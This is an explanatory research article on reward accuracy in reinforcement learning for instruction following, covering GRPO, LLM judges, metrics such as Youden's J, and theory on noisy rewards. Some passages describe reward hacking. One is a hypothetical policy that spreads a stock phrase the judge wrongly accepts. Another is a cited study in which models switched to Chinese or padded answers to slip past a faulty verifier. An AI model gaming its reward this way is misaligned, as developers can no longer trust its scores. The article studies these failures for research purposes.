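# Do more precise rewards make language models follow new instructions better?

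## What is claimed, and how models are trained to follow instructions

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do the task a user asks for and meet every requirement the user attaches to it. Developers train this ability with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores contain errors, and a widely repeated claim is that more accurate scores produce models that follow instructions better, including kinds of instructions that were not in their training.

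### One request and its score

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report in no more than 100 words and in a polite, professional tone. The summary is the task, and each requirement attached to it is a constraint. The word limit is a hard constraint, meaning that a short program can check it. The program splits the answer at the spaces, counts the words, and returns 1 if there are 100 or fewer and 0 otherwise. The tone is a soft constraint, because checking it takes judgement. Developers usually give the request and the answer to another language model, called the judge, and ask it for a yes or no.

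Now suppose the model writes a curt answer of 92 words. It scores 1 for word count and 0 for tone, and the developer has to combine these into a single reward. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores, so the answer gets 0. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) averages the hard and soft scores, so the answer gets 0.5.

Even hard constraints can be difficult to check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give the example of an email that must end with the line "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the line in bold, the formatting marks break a simple text match and produce a false negative. They therefore add a looser score that repeats the check after removing the formatting, the first line or the last line. This can produce false positives, because an answer over the word limit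 may pass once a line is removed. For a soft constraint such as "write with a funny tone", Zhou and colleagues point out that the standard itself is unclear.

The two checks on the summary cover its length and tone, but not whether it summarises the right report. A courteous 90-word paragraph about something else would get full marks even if both checks were perfectly accurate. A reward's coverage, meaning how much of the request it checks, is separate from how accurately it checks.

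### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and whatever scores its answers the reward model. Most of the experiments on instruction following use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of different answers to the same prompt. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 per prompt, Peng and colleagues 16, Zeng and colleagues 8.
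2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group and computes an "advantage", which is positive for answers above the group's average and negative for those below it.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes the words of the above-average answers more likely and those of the below-average answers less likely. A cap on the size of each step, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the change small.

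For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take eight answers to the summary request, of which two meet both constraints and earn 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two good answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six bad ones about −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The advantage depends only on how an answer compares with its peers, which is why GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

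In the same example, if the judge wrongly scores one of the six bad answers as polite, three answers earn 1. The rude answer rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training pushes the policy towards it, and the two good answers drop from +1.73 to +1.29.

### Rules, judges and preference models

Rules take almost no compute to run. *Tulu 3* (2024) used them in a final training stage, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", for skills with checkable answers such as mathematics and precise instruction following. Each type of constraint needs its own checker, but writing checkers has become easier. Peng and colleagues had a language model write the code for length, format and keyword constraints, then checked the code by hand and found almost no errors. They sent every other kind of constraint to a judge. Whether a constraint counts as hard or soft therefore depends partly on how much effort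 a developer puts into writing checkers.

A judge can check any constraint that can be put into words. It can give one verdict on the whole answer or work through a checklist. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use a checklist and set the reward to the fraction of items passed. In their example, the answer must have three bullet points, mention Paris, and not use the word "travel". An answer that meets two of these requirements gets a reward of 2/3. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from when no answer in the group meets every requirement, but it also rewards answers the user would reject. Some developers prompt an off-the-shelf model to act as judge, and others train one for the job. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained theirs by rewarding it for matching human annotators' verdicts item by item.

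The third source is a trained preference model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network to predict which answer people prefer. The network gives each answer a single score. It can give a low score to a useless summary that breaks no stated constraint, but the score doesn't show which requirement failed. He et al. add that such models need a lot of comparison data and are prone to reward hacking, where the policy raises its measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

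Developers also combine these sources. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek used only rules while training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning tasks, then introduced preference models in a later stage that covered general requests.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak form of the claim about accurate rewards is only about the constraints in the training data. The claim is that a policy meets those constraints more often when its reward agrees better with correct judgements. For example, if the judge passes a tenth of all rude summaries instead of half, the policy should become more polite. The claim is probably true in general, since training reinforces whatever gets rewarded. Dash and colleagues report a similar effect in their experiments, where the quality of both the verifier (a reward model that gives pass or fail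 verdicts) and the checklist affected how the trained models turned out.

The strong form of the claim is that better agreement also improves behavior the reward never scored. A policy trained with accurate rewards for word counts would also become more polite, or better at a kind of formatting that was never checked. Training would have to change something more general than counting, perhaps how reliably the policy follows instructions of any kind. Zeng and colleagues believe it does. They call the result a transferable "meta-skill" and argue that precise rewards contribute more to it than diverse constraints do.

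A rival view is that training on many different constraints is what helps a model follow new ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The disagreement matters to anyone with a limited budget, who can spend it on a better checker for the constraints already in the data or on more kinds of constraint.

### Levels of generalisation

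"Things the reward never scored" can be separated into five levels, roughly in order of distance from the training reward.

1. New prompts with known constraint types. The reward scored word limits on summaries, and the test sets a word limit for a cover letter. A different limit or a different phrasing belongs here too, and so does a change of setting. Multi-IF, for instance, is a benchmark that carries familiar hard constraints into three-turn conversations in eight languages.
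2. New hard constraint types. The test asks for something that a program can check but that no checker in training did, such as two statements for every question.
3. Soft constraints. A policy whose rewards came only from rules now has to get a tone, a style or an intended audience right.
4. The quality of the answer to the request itself. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, where sticking to the constraint pulls against writing a usable recipe. Benchmarks that check only constraints can miss this altogether, as Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*.
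5. Unrelated skills such as mathematics. Here the worry is often a loss. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) treats instruction following and general reasoning as distinct abilities and warns that training for one often comes at the expense of the other, whereas Peng and colleagues found mathematics and general knowledge largely intact after their training.

Success at one level is weak evidence about the next. A policy can learn 25 kinds of formatting rule thoroughly and still be no better at sounding polite. The level depends on the training data as much as on the test. Peng and colleagues rewarded hard and soft constraints together, so their models' improvement on a test of style is no evidence of transfer from hard constraints to soft ones. It would be evidence if the models had been trained on hard constraints alone.

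### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks come up again and again in this literature.

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of hard constraint, such as word counts, forbidden words and JSON output. Short programs grade the answers.

IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues, tests whether models can follow 58 types of hard constraint that IFEval lacks. Its 300 prompts are based on real chatbot conversations, and Python functions grade the responses.

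CFBench (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) consists of 1,000 Chinese-language requests whose constraints fall into ten main categories, including content, length, style and situation. GPT-4o grades each answer against a checklist specific to the request.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how many constraints a model can satisfy at once. Its 820 instructions have from one to five constraints, added one at a time. It grades closed-ended tasks with rules and open-ended ones with GPT-4.

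AdvancedIF, from He and colleagues, has 1,645 expert-written prompts. They test how well models follow complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts (standing instructions a developer gives before the user's first message). OpenAI's o3-mini grades each answer against criteria that a human expert wrote, and the answer must meet all of them.

Peng and colleagues use a different test, also called IFBench, in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

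Scores also need careful reading because a benchmark can count either the share of constraints met or the share of requests in which the model met every constraint, and the two can differ widely. On CFBench, GPT-4o satisfied 89% of the constraints but only 65% of the requests in full. The stricter count is closer to what a user cares about, and Zeng and colleagues report that one. Many models also score so high on IFEval that there is little room left to show improvement. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9 on it before He and colleagues trained the model and 90.0 afterwards, while its AdvancedIF average rose from 51.4 to 58.1.

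Papers that use a language model for grading don't always use the same one. Jiang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 for FollowBench, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A difference of a point or two between FollowBench scores from separate papers may therefore come from the graders. A further risk, specific to the strong claim, is that a policy trained against one language-model judge may have learned patterns that another judge also scores highly. Its score for soft constraints would then rise without any improvement in tone or style.

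## Measuring how well a reward agrees with correct judgements

Both the weak and the strong claim are about how closely a reward agrees with correct judgements, so testing either one requires measuring that agreement. Researchers usually compare the reward with careful people's judgements of the same answers. The choice of answers and of agreement measure can change which reward looks better.

### Collecting answers and labels

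The answers should come from the policy itself, on the prompts and constraints that will be used in its training. Having a model write bad answers deliberately is quicker, but the violations may be unusually easy to spot. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in multi-turn conversations, tested its candidate judges on pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a constraint and one written to break it. Every judge was better at recognising violations than compliance.

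The pattern reversed in *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), where failures arose naturally. A small model answered each request, and people labelled each constraint as met, partly met or violated. Judges did best on constraints the answer had met, worse on clear violations, and worst on partly met constraints, which most judges marked as met more often than as partly met. That tendency is a real error, although part of the gap between categories comes from the score Lee and colleagues used, which tends to be lower for rare categories.

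The policy also makes different mistakes as it changes during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, recommends measuring the verifier's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. It cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them.

Next come the human labels. Labellers read the request, the answer and one constraint, and record whether the answer meets it. At least two people should do this independently, because their disagreements show how unclear the constraint is. Raw agreement can flatter them. If most answers comply, two people who tick "met" almost every time will agree a lot by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

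$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the first round of labelling for *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the labellers agreed on 92% of items, with a kappa of 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed on about 76% by chance. In a later round of cross-checking, annotators agreed with the final labels 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

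Using a stronger language model in place of the people would save money but could make the check less reliable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that automatic judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven of their datasets with graded ratings, so a second judge would often have confirmed the first one's mistakes. Errors seem to overlap less on yes-or-no criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that only 16% to 21% of the errors of three leading judges overlapped on their benchmark, RuVerBench.

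Labels made by models can also favour the models that made them. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used panels of language models to label 3,486 verdicts, and people agreed with a sample of the labels 85% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was one of the two models that settled the hardest cases. It then came first among the judges tested on those cases, and some of its lead may come from having helped to label them.

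### Precision, recall of violations and Youden's J

Once the answers are labelled, the researcher runs the judge on them and counts how many compliant answers and how many violations it accepts and rejects. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 comply with the constraint and 300 violate it. Judge A is lenient, accepting 95% of the compliant answers but rejecting only 30% of the violations. Judge B is stricter, accepting 80% of the compliant answers and rejecting 85% of the violations.

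| | A accepts | A rejects | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 compliant answers | 665 | 35 | 560 | 140 |
| 300 violating answers | 210 | 90 | 45 | 255 |

A false positive is a violating answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a compliant answer that it rejects. Three numbers summarise the table.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that really comply. Judge A accepts 875 answers, of which 665 comply, so its precision is 76.0%. Judge B accepts 605, of which 560 comply, so its precision is 92.6%.

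Recall of violations is the share of violating answers that the judge rejects, which is 30% for judge A and 85% for judge B.

Youden's J is the rate at which the judge accepts compliant answers minus the rate at which it accepts violating ones:

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{complies}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{violates})$$

J is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 for judge A and 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 for judge B. A perfect judge has a J of 1, while one that accepts good and bad answers equally often, whether by flipping a coin or accepting everything, has a J of 0. Many papers instead report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected. It carries the same information, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

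All three numbers favour judge B, but they behave differently when the policy changes.

### Precision depends on the policy as well as the judge

Suppose training works and 900 of the next 1,000 answers comply. If judge A's two acceptance rates stay the same, it accepts 855 compliant answers and 70 violations. Its precision rises from 76.0% to 92.4%, almost exactly judge B's precision on the original policy, but its J is still 0.25 and it accepts 70% of the violations, as before.

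A short formula shows where the increase came from. If $c$ is the share of answers that comply, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{complies})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{violates})}$$

The last factor depends on the judge, and for judge A it is about 1.36 throughout. The factor before it depends on the policy, and it rose from 2.3 to 9. For a judge that accepts everything, the last factor is 1, so its precision equals the compliance rate, which was 70% before training and 90% after. Precision therefore means little without the compliance rate. Judge A's precision of 92.4% is only slightly higher than the 90% that accepting every answer would have given.

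Precision also depends on which verdict it is calculated for. Of the answers each judge *rejected*, 72.0% really violate the constraint for judge A and 64.6% for judge B, so a paper that reports this figure reverses their ranking. Some papers also use "precision" loosely to mean overall agreement with human labels.

Overall agreement, or accuracy, has the same weakness. On the original policy, judge B is right 81.5% of the time and judge A 75.5%. On the improved policy, judge A is right 88.5% of the time and judge B 80.5%, but a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. MCJudgeBench has a similar problem. Its labellers marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so always answering "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. Only three of the eleven judge set-ups that Lee and colleagues tested did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the most even performance across the three labels,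 was right 82.8% of the time.

When most answers in a test set are bad, accuracy favors checklists that reject too much. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, describe a checklist that rejected nearly everything, including 94% of the correct answers. It would still be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the answers were flawed.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J, or equivalently balanced accuracy, because it doesn't depend on how many answers comply or on which verdict counts as positive. They also show that if one policy complies more often than another, the gap between their pass rates under a judge is the true gap multiplied by J. In the example, where compliance rose by 20 points, from 70% to 90%, judge A's pass rate would rise by only 5 points and judge B's by 13. Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000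 choices between three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the best judge for ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1, a score built from precision and recall.

J treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which may be wrong for training, so a careful report also gives both acceptance rates. J stays constant only while those rates do, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi gives reason to doubt that they will. Suppose the improved policy's remaining violations are subtler, and judge B now catches 60% of them instead of 85%. Its J falls from 0.65 to 0.40, but its precision rises from 92.6% to 94.7% because there are so few violations left to let through. A developer who watched only precision would think the reward was improving, even though the judge now misses a larger share of violations.

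A better policy also makes J harder to measure, because it produces fewer violations to test the judge on. If $a$ and $b$ are the acceptance rates for compliant and violating answers, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of each, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_a} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n_b}}$$

With 700 compliant and 300 violating answers, judge A's J is 0.25 ± 0.05 at 95% confidence. With 900 and 100, the margin grows to ± 0.09. MCJudgeBench has 65 clear violations, so if a judge detected half of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be 12 percentage points higher or lower. The margins are wider when several labels come from the same answer, because errors on those labels tend to occur together.

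### How accurate the judges are

IF-RewardBench is the most useful test of judges for this subject because, as in a GRPO group, a single model wrote several answers to each instruction. Wen and colleagues collected 842 instructions, including single requests, longer conversations and system prompts. Each instruction received eight answers, and 6,011 answers from 16 models remained after filtering. Two people judged each answer against every constraint, except where an existing program could check it. According to the final labels, the answers followed 74.6% of the constraints.

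The benchmark tests whether a judge can tell if each constraint was followed and whether its verdicts put the answers in the right order. One answer ranks above another only if it follows every constraint the other follows and at least one more. Annotators reviewed the pairs ranked this way and kept the 71% that two people agreed were clear, which left 9,145 pairs. The benchmark measures ordering with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge orders every pair correctly, about 0 when it does no better than chance, and −1 when it gets every pair backwards.

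| Judge | F1 on followed constraints | F1 on violations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

F1 on violations combines the share of violations a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On the original 1,000 answers, judge A would score 0.42 and judge B 0.73. Gemini-3-Pro therefore scores somewhat below judge B, and Qwen-3-32B scores below judge A.

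The column for followed constraints shows much smaller differences, but it is misleading because 74.6% of constraints were followed. A judge that accepted everything would score about 0.85, roughly the same as Qwen-3-32B. This comparison is approximate because the benchmark averages F1 over instructions. Good and poor judges on this benchmark differ mostly in whether they notice violations. Wen and colleagues also found that judges handled numerical and format constraints better than constraints on style or situation. Judges fell furthest behind people on these soft constraints, for which developers most need a judge.

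Trained preference models did worse, and none of those tested reached a rank correlation of 0.2. Wen and colleagues report that a judge's score on their benchmark also correlates with how well it picks the best of eight answers, though picking answers is a different task from training a policy.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better. On RuVerBench, published in June 2026, Gemini-3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% (a J of about 0.89) on criteria for research reports, compared with 94.5% for human labellers. On long records of coding work, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% (a J of about 0.79), compared with 90.5% for people. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B had a J of 0.80 on the reports but only 0.48 on the coding records. RuVerBench leaves out criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, so these results are little evidence of how well models judge a constraint like "be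 funny". For clearly worded criteria, though, the best judges are now about as reliable as human labellers. A developer may still choose a weaker judge, because training needs a very large number of verdicts.

### When constraints accumulate

Judges on IF-RewardBench ranked answers less accurately when the instruction had more constraints. They also did worse in long conversations and on stronger models' answers, which are better and differ less from one another.

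One likely reason is that many judges read the whole list of constraints and give all their verdicts at once. Pan and colleagues compared this with asking about one constraint per call. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% with the whole list to 82.2% with separate calls, and its J rose from 0.41 to 0.64. Qwen2.5-32B's balanced accuracy rose from 69.9% to 77.4%. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge checking several constraints at once is more likely to miss one, and that separate calls stop the decisions from interfering with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch mention a related problem in human raters, the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others.

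Checking each criterion in a separate call helps more when the evidence is harder to find. On RuVerBench's coding records, which average 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), every judge tested lost accuracy, often more than ten points, when it checked four or five criteria per call. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the effects were small, with some gains and some losses.

The evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues had their judges check the whole list at once, partly because earlier work had found that reasoning models did better that way. If Pan and colleagues' result applies here, some scores in the table above are too low. Lee and colleagues found that most judges were less consistent across repeated runs on instructions with two constraints than on those with more. A judge can be consistently wrong, but this finding suggests that a long list is not a problem in itself.

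Checking each constraint with a separate call to the judge takes a lot of compute. If the policy generates 16 answers to a prompt with five constraints, scoring them takes 80 calls instead of 16, and training repeats this for thousands of prompts.

They also don't stop errors from compounding when the developer combines the verdicts. If the reward multiplies the verdicts, as Zeng and colleagues' does, an answer must pass every check. Asgari and colleagues point out that ten checks which each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers will together pass only about 60% of correct answers. In their experiments, multiplying the separate pass rates predicted the combined rate to within two percentage points.

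The same arithmetic can change which judge is better. Take an answer that meets all $n$ constraints and another that breaks exactly one, and assume that the judge's errors on different constraints are independent. If $a$ is again the rate at which the judge accepts a constraint that the answer meets, the first answer passes more often than the second by

$$J \times a^{\,n-1}$$

With one constraint this is J, and judge B leads by 0.65 to 0.25. With five, its lead shrinks to 0.27 against 0.20. With seven, judge A is slightly ahead, by 0.18 to 0.17, because judge B wrongly rejects a fifth of compliant answers on every constraint, so a fully compliant answer becomes less likely to pass as constraints are added. If the reward averages the verdicts instead, as in the VERIF experiments, the expected gap between the two answers is J divided by $n$, and judge B keeps its full relative advantage. A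 judge's J on single constraints is therefore not enough to tell how accurate the final reward is, so J is worth measuring again on the combined reward.

### Wrong verdicts and missing checks

These numbers measure only the checks in the reward. A judge can have a J of 1 on length and tone while the reward still gives a full score to the polite paragraph about the wrong report.

Asgari and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They built simulated cloud systems with known security problems and had a judge grade 24 correct reports on them and 48 with a deliberate flaw. They kept the judge the same and changed the number of handwritten checks. The judge caught 52% of the flawed reports with two checks, 74% with four, and all of them with six. It passed about 96% of the correct reports each time. Measured against the quality of the whole report, J rose from 0.48 to 0.70 to 0.96.

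Labellers have to say whether an answer meets each constraint on the list and whether it does what the user asked. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the first set of labels gives the judge's accuracy. If an answer meets every constraint but doesn't do what the user asked, the reward doesn't cover everything in the request.

Wrong verdicts and badly chosen criteria also need different remedies. Gupta and Joshi note that a better judge reduces wrong verdicts but doesn't fix a badly chosen list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in some training runs, stronger verifiers greatly reduced the exploitation of wrong verdicts, but factual correctness and conciseness still got worse.

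Adding checks helps only if they test what the task requires. Asgari and colleagues also had a language model write twelve checks for each of their simulated systems. With these checks, the judge caught every flawed report but passed only 4% of the correct ones. Nearly every check that failed a correct report required something the task did not, such as a recommendation to switch off anonymous access. The reward was therefore wrong even though the judge correctly found that the recommendation was missing.

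## What theory predicts when the reward makes mistakes

Judge B (J = 0.65) agrees with correct judgements much better than judge A (J = 0.25). Whether it would also train a better policy depends on the kind of mistakes the two judges make. If the mistakes are random, theory predicts that judge A will mostly slow training down. If the policy can learn to cause the mistakes, training can stall or make the policy worse, even if the judge was nearly always right at the start.

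### Random errors weaken the signal

An error is random, in the sense used here, if its probability depends only on whether the answer complies. It is as if the judge reached the correct verdict and then sometimes flipped it by chance. Let $r^*$ be the correct verdict (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ the reward the judge gives. If $a$ and $b$ are again the acceptance rates for compliant and violating answers, a compliant answer earns $a$ on average and a violating one earns $b$. One formula covers both cases:

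$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = b + (a-b)\,r^* = b + J\,r^*$$

The expected reward is $b + Jr^*$, where $b$ is the false positive rate and $r^*$ is the true reward. For judge A that is $0.70 + 0.25r^*$, and for judge B it is $0.15 + 0.65r^*$. Judge A gives higher rewards, but this has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward. If a share $c$ of the answers comply, the expected average is $b + Jc$, and subtracting it leaves $J(r^* - c)$, which is $J$ times the result with a perfect judge.

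GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors also change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors multiply the expected update by exactly $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the rewards actually given. When 70% of answers comply, the expected update is about 35% of its error-free size with judge A and about 61% with judge B.

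Within a single group, a false positive still pulls the policy towards a bad answer, as it did with the rude summary in the first section. If three of eight answers are correct and the judge wrongly accepts a fourth, the advantage of that fourth answer rises from −0.77 to +1. The advantage of each correct answer falls from +1.29 to +1, and that of each remaining failure falls from −0.77 to −1.

On average, the group still pushes the model toward correct answers, because the three correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the five failing ones average −0.6. If the errors are random, the next false positive will probably have a different fault, so training doesn't repeatedly reinforce any one fault.

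### Speed and direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about whole training runs. In the simplest version of their model, the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $c$, which changes during training as follows:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. J is the only quantity on the right that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. If J is positive, the policy keeps improving until it is always right, however noisy the reward is. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, it gets steadily worse. A larger positive J only makes training faster. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The equation also shows that learning is slow when the policy is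 nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Learning can't begin if the policy never produces a correct answer, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, sampling eight answers per problem. Unit tests gave the correct verdicts, and the researchers flipped these verdicts at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

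| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction was as predicted in every row. The collapse at −0.1 may be exaggerated, since a failing policy tends to write answers that exceed the length limit, and the training software gives those a reward of 0 whether or not they were heading toward a correct answer. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the prediction, that every positive J leads to the same endpoint. Accuracy rose for every positive J, but the curves were still far apart when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would have ended.

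Some results in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit the theory less neatly. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, even though J was 0 and the policy should have learned nothing. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. A gain in one model family may therefore have little to do with the reward's accuracy.

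### False positives and false negatives at equal J

Two rows of the table have the same J of 0.3, but the policy solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar gap at lower error rates. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after training with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

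Rad and colleagues connect the gap to how fast the last errors disappear, but that part of their theory predicts the opposite gap. In it, the remaining error falls as the inverse square of training time without false negatives, but only as the inverse of training time with them. The factor $J/\tilde\sigma$ in their equation explains the gap better. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the factor is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the difference is smaller, at about 25%, because a verifier that rejects so many answers leaves most groups with no reward.

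By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once the policy is right more than half the time. Policies often meet most individual constraints before instruction-following training starts, so false negatives could be the more harmful error there, as long as the errors are random. The formula is probably incomplete, though. In the second experiment, the model's average accuracy was close to 50%, where the two kinds of error should have done about equal harm, although that average could come from a mixture of very easy and very hard problems.

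### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

A policy that learns more slowly catches up only if training continues for long enough. Developers usually fix the number of steps in advance, so a noisy reward leaves them with a worse model, even if it would have caught up with more training.

The penalty for leaving the starting policy can make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues switched it off in their experiments. With the penalty on, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the start, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the start. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always lower the final accuracy in this case. In their model, the final compliance rate $c$ satisfies

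$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{c_0}{1-c_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}\right)$$

where $c_0$ is the starting rate and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Suppose 70% of answers comply at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the policy ends up at almost 100% with a perfect judge, 91% with judge B and 85% with judge A. With $\beta = 0.1$, all three end above 99.9%. The loss is therefore real in theory but can be too small to notice, depending on the penalty.

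El Mansouri and colleagues found a much larger loss in practice when they trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. It scored 52.2% with correct rewards, 39.5% when J was 0.7 and 24.9% when J was 0.3. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.2-3B were 52.8%, 51.0% and 52.6%. Reducing J to 0.3 therefore lowered Qwen's score by 27 points but Llama's by only 0.2, so J alone isn't enough to predict the size of the loss. The training set-up may also have contributed, because these runs had a fixed length and didn't cap the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the cap in a short test raised a noisy run's score by about 6 points.

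Random errors rescale the signal in a known way, so a developer who can estimate both error rates can partly correct for them. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates of an existing reward model on labelled examples and used them to correct the updates. Llama-3.2-1B's score on school mathematics rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The correction assumes that the errors are random.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

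Many real errors follow a pattern. Suppose that 20% of a policy's summaries are polite, and that the judge accepts every polite summary and any rude one that contains a certain stock phrase. The phrase appears in 5% of both polite and rude summaries, so J is 0.95. Summaries with the phrase always get a reward of 1, while the others get 0.2 on average. GRPO therefore reinforces the phrase, which is probably much easier to learn than politeness. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate rises. Once every summary contains it, every summary passes, so J and all the advantages are 0, and the policy stops learning while many of its summaries are still rude.

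The outcome is worse if the phrase tends to come with especially rude summaries, because learning to use the phrase then also makes the policy less polite. According to the random-error theory, this can't happen, because a judge that makes only false positives can't have a J below 0 and so can never make the policy worse. The theory fails here because it assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failing answer.

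Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors using sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Both models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. They then introduced various faults into the verifier and tracked both true accuracy and reward.

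Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly just delayed learning. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic. A study of instruction following would have to count such workarounds as failures, since a user who writes in English probably doesn't want an answer in Chinese.

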